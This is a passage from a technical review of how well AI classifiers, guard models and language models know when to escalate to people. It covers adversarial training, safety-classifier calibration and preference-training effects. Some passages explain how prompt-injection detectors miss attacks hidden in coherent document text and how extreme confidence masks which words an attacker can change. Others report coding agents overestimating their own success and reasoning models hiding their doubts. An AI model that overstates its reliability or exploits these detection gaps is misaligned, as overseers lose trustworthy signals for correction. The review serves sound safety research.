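Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, compared natural language inference models trained on ordinary data with models trained on ANLI, a dataset of examples that annotators wrote to fool existing models. The models trained only on adversarial data had similar accuracy but were more overconfident, especially on ambiguous inputs. Mixing in ordinary data reduced this overconfidence. According to a correction in the paper's code repository, the ordinary data came from three datasets, not two. The same three datasets made up all the ordinary training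 data for the models that ANLI's annotators first tried to fool, which makes the comparison fairer.

The way annotators collect adversarial data may explain the result. They keep examples on which they disagree with the model, and ambiguous sentences can cause disagreement even when the model's answer is reasonable. If these examples stay in the dataset with a single label, the model learns to be certain about examples on which people disagree. Checkers may instead remove them because they can't agree on a label, and then the model rarely sees a case that calls for low confidence.

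Suppose 100 inputs resemble the guitar case, and 60% of readers would choose "neither" for each. A well-calibrated model would answer "neither" with a confidence of 0.60, so a threshold of 0.90 would send all 100 to a person. A model that answers "neither" with a confidence of 0.95 is just as accurate, but the system would accept all 100 answers, and a typical reader would reject about 40 of them.

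Overconfidence is concentrated on ambiguous inputs partly because clear inputs leave little room for it. A model that is right 98% of the time on clear inputs can be overconfident by at most 2 percentage points there. But if confidence rises mainly on ambiguous inputs, it also moves closer to the confidence on clear ones, which makes it harder to separate the two with a new threshold.

### When high confidence looks like robustness

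Attacks on text classifiers change words or letters until the model gives a different answer. To choose the changes, an attack typically measures how much each one lowers the probability of the model's current answer. This search fails if the probability barely changes, even when a successful attack exists.

Suppose a film-review classifier prefers "positive" to "negative" by 4 points of raw score, and an attacker cuts the lead to 3 by replacing one word. Confidence falls from 0.982 to 0.953, so the attacker can see that the change helped. Dividing the raw scores by a temperature of 0.1 turns those leads into 40 and 30, and both confidences round to exactly 1 in the usual 32-bit arithmetic. The model gives the same answers and is just as easy to fool, but the attacker can no longer use its confidence to see which words matter.

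Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that some adversarial training has this effect by accident. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and attacked it in four ways. The table shows results for PWWS, an attack that replaces words. In the last column, the attacker adjusts the temperature on a copy of the model, finds altered reviews that fool the copy, and uses them on the original.

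| Training | Confidence, clean | Confidence, attacked | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy, temperature adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1% | 86.0% | 20.4% | – |
| Ordinary, very low temperature | 99.98% | 99.95% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary, normalised updates | 99.96% | 99.93% | 53.0% | 21.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 97.6% | 87.3% | 26.7% | – |
| Adversarial (PGD), normalised updates | 99.96% | 99.90% | 64.5% | 25.2% |
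| Adversarial (DDi-AT) | 99.97% | 99.91% | 61.1% | 23.1% |

DDi-AT, an image classification method, seemed to triple the model's accuracy under attack, but nearly all of the gain disappeared once the attacker adjusted the temperature. Clean accuracy was between 88% and 89% for every model in the table.

The extreme confidence came from DDi-AT's gradient normalisation, which rescales every update of the model's parameters to the same length, and not from the adversarial examples. When Raina and colleagues removed that step, average confidence on clean reviews fell to 97.0%, the same as with ordinary training. When they added it to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, confidence rose to 99.96%. A likely reason is that updates normally shrink as a model comes to fit its training data, whereas normalised updates stay the same length and keep pushing confidence up.

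On text, PGD alters the numerical vectors that represent words, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. Standard PGD training raised confidence by only half a point, about the variation between training runs, and brought a small but real gain in robustness. This is the best evidence here on adversarial training itself, and it doesn't support the claim that such training makes text classifiers overconfident.

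DDi-AT's accuracy also depended on the number of steps used to search for adversarial examples during training. With three steps per example, its apparent accuracy was 61% and its real accuracy was 23%. With seven steps, apparent accuracy fell to 40% but real accuracy rose to 31%, so a developer who compared only apparent accuracy would have picked the weaker model.

Robustness scores and confidence therefore have to be tested together. Changing the temperature alone can move measured robustness from 20% to 59%. An attack that fails to find a model's errors also distorts an escalation test, because the count of accepted errors leaves them out. On the DDi-AT model, such a test would report too few errors under attack, and those it did find would have confidence near 1. Very low confidence can also hamper an attack, though less. In that case ordinary recalibration was not enough to restore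 the attack, and the researchers had to search for the temperature at which it worked best.

Rescaling can't repair any damage to the ranking used for escalation, because with two labels, changing the temperature doesn't alter the order of the cases. After recalibration, the ordinary model that had been given a very low temperature averaged 90% confidence on clean reviews and 76% on attacked ones, while DDi-AT averaged 90% and 88%. A confidence threshold would therefore be much less effective at separating attacked reviews from clean ones with DDi-AT. The comparison doesn't include ordinary training with normalised updates, so normalisation may again be the cause.

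The paper's figures for expected calibration error (ECE) are less useful. It reports 0.49 for the ordinary model, but a model with 89% accuracy and 97% average confidence can have an ECE of at most 0.14 on the same reviews.

### Safety classifiers on everyday prompts

Many chat services run a guard model alongside the main one. The guard is usually a smaller language model fine-tuned to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, and its confidence comes from the probabilities it assigns to those two words. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guard models in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024). Average ECE ranged from 14% to 29% on prompts and 11% to 28% on replies, and several models gave most of their answers a confidence above 90%.

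A single word could change these scores a lot. Meta's original Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 76% chance of being safe, but gave a prompt containing only the word "unsafe" an 18% chance.

The newer guard models available by 2026 were not reliably better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on seven sets of mostly ordinary prompts and replies. The table shows five of the models. The ranking score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when harmful items get higher risk scores than harmless ones. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes most heavily.

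| Guard model | Ranking score | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7% | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7% | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3% | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1% | 12.7% | 1.69 |

Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking harmful items but only eighth of the 13 on expected calibration error (ECE). Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor on all three measures, and its high log loss suggests that it made some errors with extreme confidence.

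LLaDA-Guard, Lek and colleagues' own model, had the lowest ECE of all 13. It compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each help it reconstruct hidden words in the text, rather than predicting the label directly. The researchers credit this approach for the better calibration. However, when they tested the same model with direct prediction, they reported only its classification scores, not its ECE, so the underlying language model may also have contributed.

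The fall in ECE between the two studies isn't evidence of progress, because it appears even for the same model. For Llama Guard 3, Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 14.5% on the ToxicChat prompts, and Lek and colleagues report 7.7%. The gap is similar on two other prompt sets used in both studies. The studies may have given the model different instructions or calculated ECE differently, and either would make comparisons between them unreliable.

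### Safety classifiers under attack

Liu and colleagues tested the guard model WildGuard on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Its F1 score was 92.8%, which means it caught most harmful prompts with few false alarms, but its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 34.9%. They see this as a sign that accurate guard models can still have unreliable confidence under attack.

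The ECE of 34.9% can't come from overconfidence alone. An F1 score of 92.8% implies an accuracy of at least 86.6%, whatever the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, so overconfidence can add at most 13.4 points to the ECE. If both figures are correct and describe the same prompts, the remaining 21.5 points or more come from answers whose confidence was too low, and an operator would face many unnecessary reviews.

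The evidence of confident errors is stronger for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an AI system in a document or web page that the system reads. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three detectors, each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts in an ordinary dataset. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the type of attack. For every type, their average confidence that a missed attack was harmless was between 0.99 and 1.00.

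That constancy follows largely from the thresholds, which were 0.004, 0.021 and 0.028. A detector misses an attack when it assigns an attack probability below its threshold, so its confidence that the attack is harmless must be at least 0.972, and at least 0.996 for one detector. Almost any detector would show high confidence on its misses by this measure.

*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a threshold of 0.5. In its comparison, the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed 93% of nearly 42,000 attacks. The missed attacks received an average attack probability of only 0.011, so these were confident errors. Temperature scaling raised that average to 0.287 but changed none of the decisions.

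The researchers then sent the least certain inputs to a reviewer, in this study another language model. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the system had to escalate 91.9% of all inputs. The main cause was poor detection rather than the confidence scores. Attacks made up 88% of the test data, and Prompt Guard 2 missed so many of them that even a perfect ranking of its errors would have required escalating about 81% of inputs. A random ranking would have required about 99%, so the detector's confidence scores carried some information.

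Biswas traced some of the confident misses to the text around an attack. One detector, ProtectAI-v2, gave a set of harmlessly worded but malicious instructions an average attack probability of 0.52 when they stood alone and 0.07 when they were inside a document. The instructions scored 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of coherent text but 0.60 with 600 characters of meaningless padding, so length didn't cause the drop.

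A detector can rank attacks above harmless documents and still miss most of them if its threshold is wrong. Biswas also used a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a detector. For attacks that hijack the system's task, it scored a random attack higher than a random harmless document 91% of the time, but it missed 80% of the attacks because the old threshold no longer suited its scores. An operator with fresh labelled data could correct much of this by resetting the threshold. ProtectAI-v2 scored the attack higher only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and no new threshold would fix that.

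A shift in the kind of input can also make a guard model escalate too much. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a small model whose developers tuned a threshold on familiar kinds of input and then applied it to new ones, such as the actions of AI agents. The paper reports that the threshold remained usable when the model was trained with a calibration loss. Without that loss, the model would have deferred most cases, though it was accurate on the few it accepted.

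Calibration can also be measured against another model's judgments instead of correct labels. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to estimate from the first few words of a chatbot's reply how likely the full reply is to be unsafe. For each beginning, they generated 16 continuations and used the share that a judge model labelled unsafe as the target. On one test, the guard model's ECE was 0.025, compared with 0.098 for the best existing guard model. But the same judge model also supplied the test targets, so a low ECE means agreement with that judge, including its mistakes.

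None of these studies trains the same guard model with and without adversarial prompts and then compares confidence. The commercial and research models differ in size, training data and definition of "unsafe", and any of these differences could affect their confidence scores.

### How preference training changes probabilities

Developers usually train chat models on human preferences as well as on example answers. People compare two answers, $y_w$ and $y_l$, and mark $y_w$ as the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, then minimizes

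$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the new model stays to the old one. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that this pushes the model towards overconfidence, because DPO fits the probability that people prefer an answer instead of the probability of the answer itself. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, fits the latter.

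A case with only two possible answers, A and B, shows how strong the push can be. Let $r$ be the old model's probability for A, $q$ the new one's, and $s$ the share of comparisons in which people prefer A. The average loss is lowest when

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\log\frac{r}{1-r}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

Suppose the old model gives A a perfectly calibrated probability of 0.60, and people also prefer A 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the new probability is 0.989. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the other standard method, has an optimum of the same form. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) gives its objective, which rewards preferred answers and subtracts $\beta$ times the distance from the old model.

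If $s$ equals $r$ on every question, preference training has the same effect as a temperature of 1/11, which doesn't change the order of the answers and can be undone by temperature scaling. The harm is greater when people's preferences don't follow the chance of being right. Suppose the old model is right with probability 0.90 on a second question, but people can't tell which answer is better and choose each half the time. Training leaves the probability at 0.90. The model is now more confident in the answer with a 60% chance of being right than in the one with a 90% chance, so an operator who escalates the less confident answer escalates the one more likely to be right.

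In practice, training stops before it reaches this optimum and answers can be worded in many ways, so these numbers overstate the effect. They also describe preference training in general. Safety training often uses the same methods but compares different replies, such as a refusal and a harmful reply. If people always prefer the refusal, $s$ is 1 and the formula sets no upper limit on the model's confidence in refusing. Experiments are needed to show whether this also affects its confidence in answers about medicine or law.

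A direct test would fine-tune two copies of the same chat model, one with safety or adversarial training and the other with the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, and test both on the same questions. None of the studies in this section does this, either for token probabilities or for confidence stated in words. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest. It reports better robust accuracy, expected calibration error and selective accuracy than existing methods, but its method trains for robustness and calibrated uncertainty together, so the results don't isolate the effect of robustness training alone.

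Measurements of stated confidence come from fully trained models. Lan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to state the probability that an input was an attack. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 17% of attacks, and the average probability it gave for the missed attacks was 0.06. On a separate calibration set, the best temperature for rescaling its probabilities was 1.6, which indicates mild overconfidence. Applying that temperature to the main test raised the expected calibration error from 0.22 to 0.27. The test didn't include a version of GPT-5.5 without preference or safety training, so we can't attribute these errors to either.

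## How well do current language models decide when to escalate?

Language models don't yet decide reliably when to escalate. Models tested in 2026 had very different thresholds for escalating and mostly overestimated their own accuracy. They often reported similarly high confidence for right and wrong answers. A separate model trained to predict whether an answer is correct works better, but under a strict error limit it still sends most hard questions to people. None of the studies in this section compares a model with and without robustness training, so they show how good the confidence scores are but not whether that training weakens them.

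### What replaces the softmax threshold?

A classifier gives one probability to its whole answer, while a language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in its answer. An operator therefore needs another way to get a single score for a language model's answer.

Token probability is the product or average of the probabilities of the tokens the model chose. It takes almost no extra computation, but many commercial services don't reveal it. It also depends on length and wording. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each multiply to only 0.36, and a model with high confidence in a fact that can be phrased in two ways may give each phrasing about half of the probability.

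Stated confidence is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. This works with any model, but the numbers bunch near the top of the scale. In *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), the median model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of test questions. The number also depends on how it is requested. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), Ghosh, Kumar and Garg asked small Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100 and, separately, for one of five labels such as "fairly confident". The two answers barely correlated (0.13). In a third version, the models could pass on a question, and they lost points for wrong answers. They passed on 27% of the questions for which they had given a confidence of at least 90.

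Agreement among samples is the share of a model's repeated answers to the same question that match in meaning. Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one. High agreement means the model would probably give the same answer again, so a mistake it makes every time also gets high agreement and looks certain.

A correctness predictor is a separate model trained on graded answers to estimate whether a new answer is right. It can use the answering model's internal activations or, if the provider hides those, only the text. It may do worse on kinds of question it wasn't trained on.

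*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compares all of these except agreement among samples. A small model, Gemma 2 2B, answered 81% of 10,705 questions correctly. Nearly all the questions asked it to find a fact in a passage. The last two columns of the table show the share of answers the system could accept while keeping 95% of the accepted answers correct, on familiar datasets and on six new ones.

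| Signal | AUROC | ECE | Coverage, familiar | Coverage, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor reading activations | 0.88 | 0.22 | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Predictor reading text (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Same model judging its answer | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The signals with the lowest calibration error were the least useful for escalation. Stated confidence took only eight values and clustered near the model's overall accuracy, much like the earlier example of a model that gives every answer 0.95. Token probability did well only when the researchers averaged it over the words of the answer, and its AUROC fell to 0.64 when they averaged it over everything the model wrote.

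On the new datasets, the model's accuracy dropped to 65%. With a fixed threshold of 0.5 on the best predictor, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 5% to 12%. The coverage figures for new data are optimistic, because Alves and Vermeersch chose the thresholds for those figures using the same answers they then tested. The study covers only one small model, and a larger one might judge its own answers better.

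Ghosh and colleagues included agreement among samples. They measured how well each signal separates right from wrong by its resolution,

$$\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\text{acc}(B_m)-a\big)^2,$$

where $B_m$ is a group of answers with similar confidence and $a$ is the overall accuracy. Resolution is zero if accuracy is the same at every confidence level. On 842 questions, agreement among ten samples had a resolution of 0.064, compared with 0.052 for a predictor reading activations and 0.032 for stated confidence. Its ECE was the worst of the three.

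Even with a fairly good confidence signal, a model must withhold many correct answers to meet a strict error limit. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, found that published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. With an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. That share was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

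### The cost rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested whether models weigh the risk of an error against the cost of asking a person. Their standard is Chow's rule with the costs written out. If acting on a wrong answer costs $c_w$, escalating costs $c_\ell$, and the answer is right with probability $p$, the model should act when

$$(1-p)\,c_w \le c_\ell, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p \ge 1-\frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

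Suppose a wrong loan decision costs \$200 and a loan officer's review costs \$50. The model should then escalate when its chance of being right is below a threshold of 0.75. At 90%, acting costs \$20 on average, which is less than a review. At 70%, acting costs \$60 on average, so the model should escalate.

If the model overestimates every probability by 0.10, its effective threshold drops to 0.65. It then acts on the 70% case, which loses \$10 on average compared with a review.

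DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models four kinds of decision with known outcomes: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. Each prompt included a hint about accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model made a prediction, then either acted on it or escalated. For each model, the researchers fitted a line to its escalation rate at different accuracies and found the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The last column shows this implicit threshold converted, using the cost rule, into a ratio of error cost to escalation cost.

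| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were always right. The prompts didn't mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But an operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would start accepting much riskier decisions without changing any setting. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold.

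The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the hint and finding which stated accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. The method assumes that removing the hint changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy, which may not hold. Averages hid large errors. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for particular types of case ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

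### Can prompting or fine-tuning fix the decision?

For two models, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence stating that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. They also let the models reason longer before deciding. The table shows how often each model's choice matched the cost rule.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
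| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but Qwen also escalated fewer cases, so its decisions were no better overall. They improved only when Qwen was given the costs and could reason about them.

Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice in 98 to 100% of cases, including on the film task, which was not in its training data.

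Without the hint, it was right only about 84% of the time on average, and 48 to 68% of the time at a cost ratio of 4. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. With a figure in that range, it will act on nearly every case at a cost ratio of 4 and escalate nearly every case at 8. The average is still as high as 84% because the same choice is right for almost every case at very low or very high cost ratios. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model how to use a probability, but an operator still has to supply an accurate one.

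### Coding agents that expect to succeed

Estimating confidence is harder for agents that carry out long tasks, because one score has to cover dozens of steps. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models of early 2026 the same 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of substantial changes to real software. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, while it was under way, or after seeing the finished code. In one variant, the reviewing agent had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

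| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| ECE, estimate before the work | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| ECE, ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, bug search | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| AUROC, estimate before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
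| AUROC, bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

After an ordinary review, the estimates were far too high and barely better than chance at telling working code from broken code. They seemed to separate the two slightly less well after the model read the finished code than after it read only the task, perhaps because plausible code is reassuring. But with 100 tasks per model, the uncertainty is large. Claude's AUROC of 0.55 has a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.67.

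Asking for bugs improved calibration in all three models. It also reduced the share of failed tasks with an estimate of 70% or more from 72% to 45%, so a threshold at 70% would accept far fewer errors. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell about equally on working code (11 points) and broken code (12 points). A standard recalibration formula improved calibration more, cutting the ECE of the ordinary review to 0.01, but the estimates remained just as poor at ranking working code above broken code. For the other two models, confidence fell more on broken code than on working code (for Claude, by 16 points compared with 8), which would help escalation, but neither difference was statistically significant. A bug search cost about twice as much as an ordinary review.

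Falling confidence during a task was not a useful warning sign of failure either. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed. An operator who stepped in whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted 97% of Claude's tasks.

### Routing by an outside predictor

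*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict whether answers from commercial models are correct, without access to those models' internals. The predictor is an open model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 32,419 graded answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Given a question and an answer, it estimates the probability that the answer is right. On 1,953 answers to new questions, its AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.610 for the confidence the answering models stated.

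The researchers then simulated a system that delivers high-scoring answers automatically and sends the rest to one of two levels of review. Their results for three of the older models, converted to 1,000 answers from each, are roughly as follows.

| | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered automatically | 350 | 430 | 340 |
| Accepted errors | 42 | 49 | 35 |
| Selective risk | 12.1% | 11.5% | 10.3% |
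| Share of all errors delivered | 9% | 12% | 7% |

The predictor blocked about nine in ten errors from automatic delivery, but roughly one in nine delivered answers was wrong. When errors were limited to 5% of delivered answers, the share of answers delivered automatically fell to between 14% and 21%. The questions were hard by design, and the models got almost half of them wrong, so an ordinary workload should allow more automation.

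Hayes and colleagues state that people must review 78 to 79% of answers for the whole system to reach 95% accuracy, but their routing figures suggest a smaller workload. Reviewers would check the 57 to 66% of answers that weren't delivered automatically. If they corrected every error in those, 3.5 to 4.9% of all answers would still be wrong.

The predictor succeeds partly by distinguishing hard kinds of question from easy ones. Within single benchmarks, its AUROC averaged 0.793 and ranged from 0.56 to 0.96. On questions that some models got right and others wrong, it ranked the right answers above the wrong ones 73% of the time. An operator whose cases are all of one type should therefore expect performance below the headline figure.

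The ranking carried over fairly well to 13 models that were not in the training data, with an average AUROC of 0.814, and 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra. However, the probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.259 on four open models. Recalibrating the scores with 100 labelled answers per model reduced this to 0.058. An operator who switches to a new model should recalibrate in the same way before reusing an old threshold.

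### Does training for reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Training models to do this seems to make them less likely to decline questions they can't answer, but it may make their stated confidence more reliable on questions that have an answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets that include questions with no definite answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the user hasn't mentioned its weight. On questions where they should have abstained, two reasoning models did so 24% less on average than the chat models they were built from, even in mathematics and science, where their accuracy had improved. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The chains of thought often contained doubts that were missing from the final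 answer, so someone who reads only the answer has no reason to escalate. A prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention in both kinds of model.

The training reward may explain part of this. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common method for training reasoning, a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so admitting doubt scores no better than a wrong guess. Suppose one method works for 60 of 100 similar problems and another works for the other 40, and the model can't tell which problem is which. Using each method in those proportions gets $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ right, while always using the first gets 60%. Training therefore favours a model that always uses the first method. Its sampled answers then agree and its token probabilities approach 1, although it is wrong on 40% of the problems.

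In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of rise in Qwen3-8B. During such training, its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of ECE that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.31 to 0.36. They also offer a proof that the best possible model puts all its probability on one correct response. That claim is too strong, because any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. However, nothing in the reward keeps confidence down when the model is unsure.

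Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a more favourable result in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on six sets of answerable questions, and the reasoning models' stated confidence was better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The tables list identical figures for two of the six models, so a copying error may have affected the exact count. On general-knowledge questions, one reasoning model had an ECE of 0.042 and its counterpart 0.129, at nearly equal accuracy. The gain in AUROC was small, from 0.769 to 0.782. Removing the parts of the reasoning in which a model explores alternatives made calibration worse.

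Both findings can be true because weighing alternatives may help a model state its confidence more accurately, while rewarding only correct answers discourages it from declining to answer. Operators may then escalate more accurately if they ask a reasoning model for its confidence, but they will see too few cases if they wait for it to say that it can't answer.

Changing the reward can undo much of the harm. Ma and colleagues rewarded the answer and the stated confidence separately, which lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 before training to 0.128 and kept the accuracy gains of ordinary reasoning training. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, trained four reasoning models with a reward that also counts abstaining as correct when a question lacks necessary information. The reward also penalizes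 a model for continuing to reason after it has noticed that information is missing. Correct abstention rose by roughly 15 to 18 percentage points, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. Abstention also improved without the penalty, which suggests that the main problem is rewards that never favour abstaining. The training and test questions came from the same two collections, so the gain may be smaller on other questions.

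## Can a model be trained to be robust and still know when to escalate?

A model can partly achieve both. On small photographs, one recent method nearly matches the most robust models' accuracy under attack, and its confidence scores are about as good for detecting errors as those from standard adversarial training. Some other methods send attacked inputs to people instead of answering them, and others improve only calibration. However the model is trained, its operator still needs labelled examples of the cases it does not escalate, because people don't normally see those.

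### Training a model to doubt attacked images

Standard adversarial training gives an altered image its original label at full strength. Stutz and colleagues weaken the label as the alteration grows, in a method they call confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT). If $y$ is the hard label, $K$ the number of classes and $\delta$ the alteration, the training target is

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\,y + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}.$$

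For an unaltered input, $\lambda$ is 1 and the target is the hard label. At the attack limit $\varepsilon$, $\lambda$ is 0 and every class gets the same probability. Stutz and colleagues set $\rho = 10$, so the target drops steeply as the alteration grows. With ten classes, an alteration of $0.1\varepsilon$ lowers the target for the correct class from 1 to 0.41, and one of $0.5\varepsilon$ lowers it to 0.10, which is chance level.

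Half of each training batch is unaltered images with their full labels, so the model still learns to answer those confidently. The attack alters each image in the other half to make the model assign the highest possible probability to any one wrong label.

CCAT solves the two-input problem from the theory section, in which standard adversarial training got every rare input wrong with a confidence of 0.9. The attack still turns the common input into the rare one, but the altered copy now has a label split evenly between the two classes, so the genuine rare examples determine which class the model predicts. If 10% of inputs are rare, the best possible model classifies both kinds correctly, with a confidence of 0.55 on the rare inputs and 0.95 on the common ones. A threshold of 0.80 escalates the rare inputs and accepts the common ones.

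To test CCAT on real images, Stutz and colleagues set each model's threshold to accept 99% of correctly classified unaltered images. They counted an image as broken if any of seven attacks, run from 84 starting points in total, produced a wrong answer above the threshold. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, this worst-case selective risk was 39.1% for CCAT and 56.0% for standard adversarial training.

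The result depended heavily on how hard the attacker tried. The best single run against CCAT reached only 23.6%, and the next best reached 13.7%. Against the standard model, one run was almost enough, reaching 52.1%. A developer who tested CCAT with only one attack would therefore greatly underestimate how many errors it accepts.

CCAT is also meant to help with attacks not used in training. On handwritten digits, the standard model's worst-case selective risk was 1.7% when each pixel could change by up to 0.3, the limit used in training, and 100% when the limit was 0.4. Stutz and colleagues report that CCAT was more robust to larger changes, changes measured in other ways and ordinary image damage, and that it lost less accuracy on unaltered images.

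CCAT fixes how confidence scores rank unaltered images against attacked ones, but it does little for calibration on unaltered images. When Qin and colleagues later tested it on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.4%, compared with 2.5% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, its ECE was worse, at 8.0% compared with 6.1%.

CCAT creates more work for human reviewers because its training target depends only on the size of the alteration, so the model learns to assign low confidence to an attacked image even when its answer would still have been right. An attacker who can't get errors past the threshold could instead overwhelm moderators by altering thousands of harmless posts. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* similarly objects that CCAT addresses overconfidence but neglects underconfidence. In its example, a small change cut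 an ordinary model's confidence in a correctly recognised Samoyed from 40.1% to 2.3%.

### Softer labels for fragile images

Qin and colleagues had found that conventional models are most overconfident on images that are easy to attack. Their remedy, adaptive label smoothing, softens the training labels most for those images. It works as follows:

1. Measure how large a change each training image needs before the model's answer flips, and sort the images into ten equal groups.
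2. Sort held-out images into ten groups in the same way.
3. After each pass through the training data, compare average confidence with accuracy in each held-out group.
4. Adjust the label for the matching training group.

If $p_r$ is the label value of the correct class in group $r$ and $\gamma$ is a step size, the adjustment is

$$p_r \leftarrow p_r - \gamma\,(\text{conf}_r - \text{acc}_r).$$

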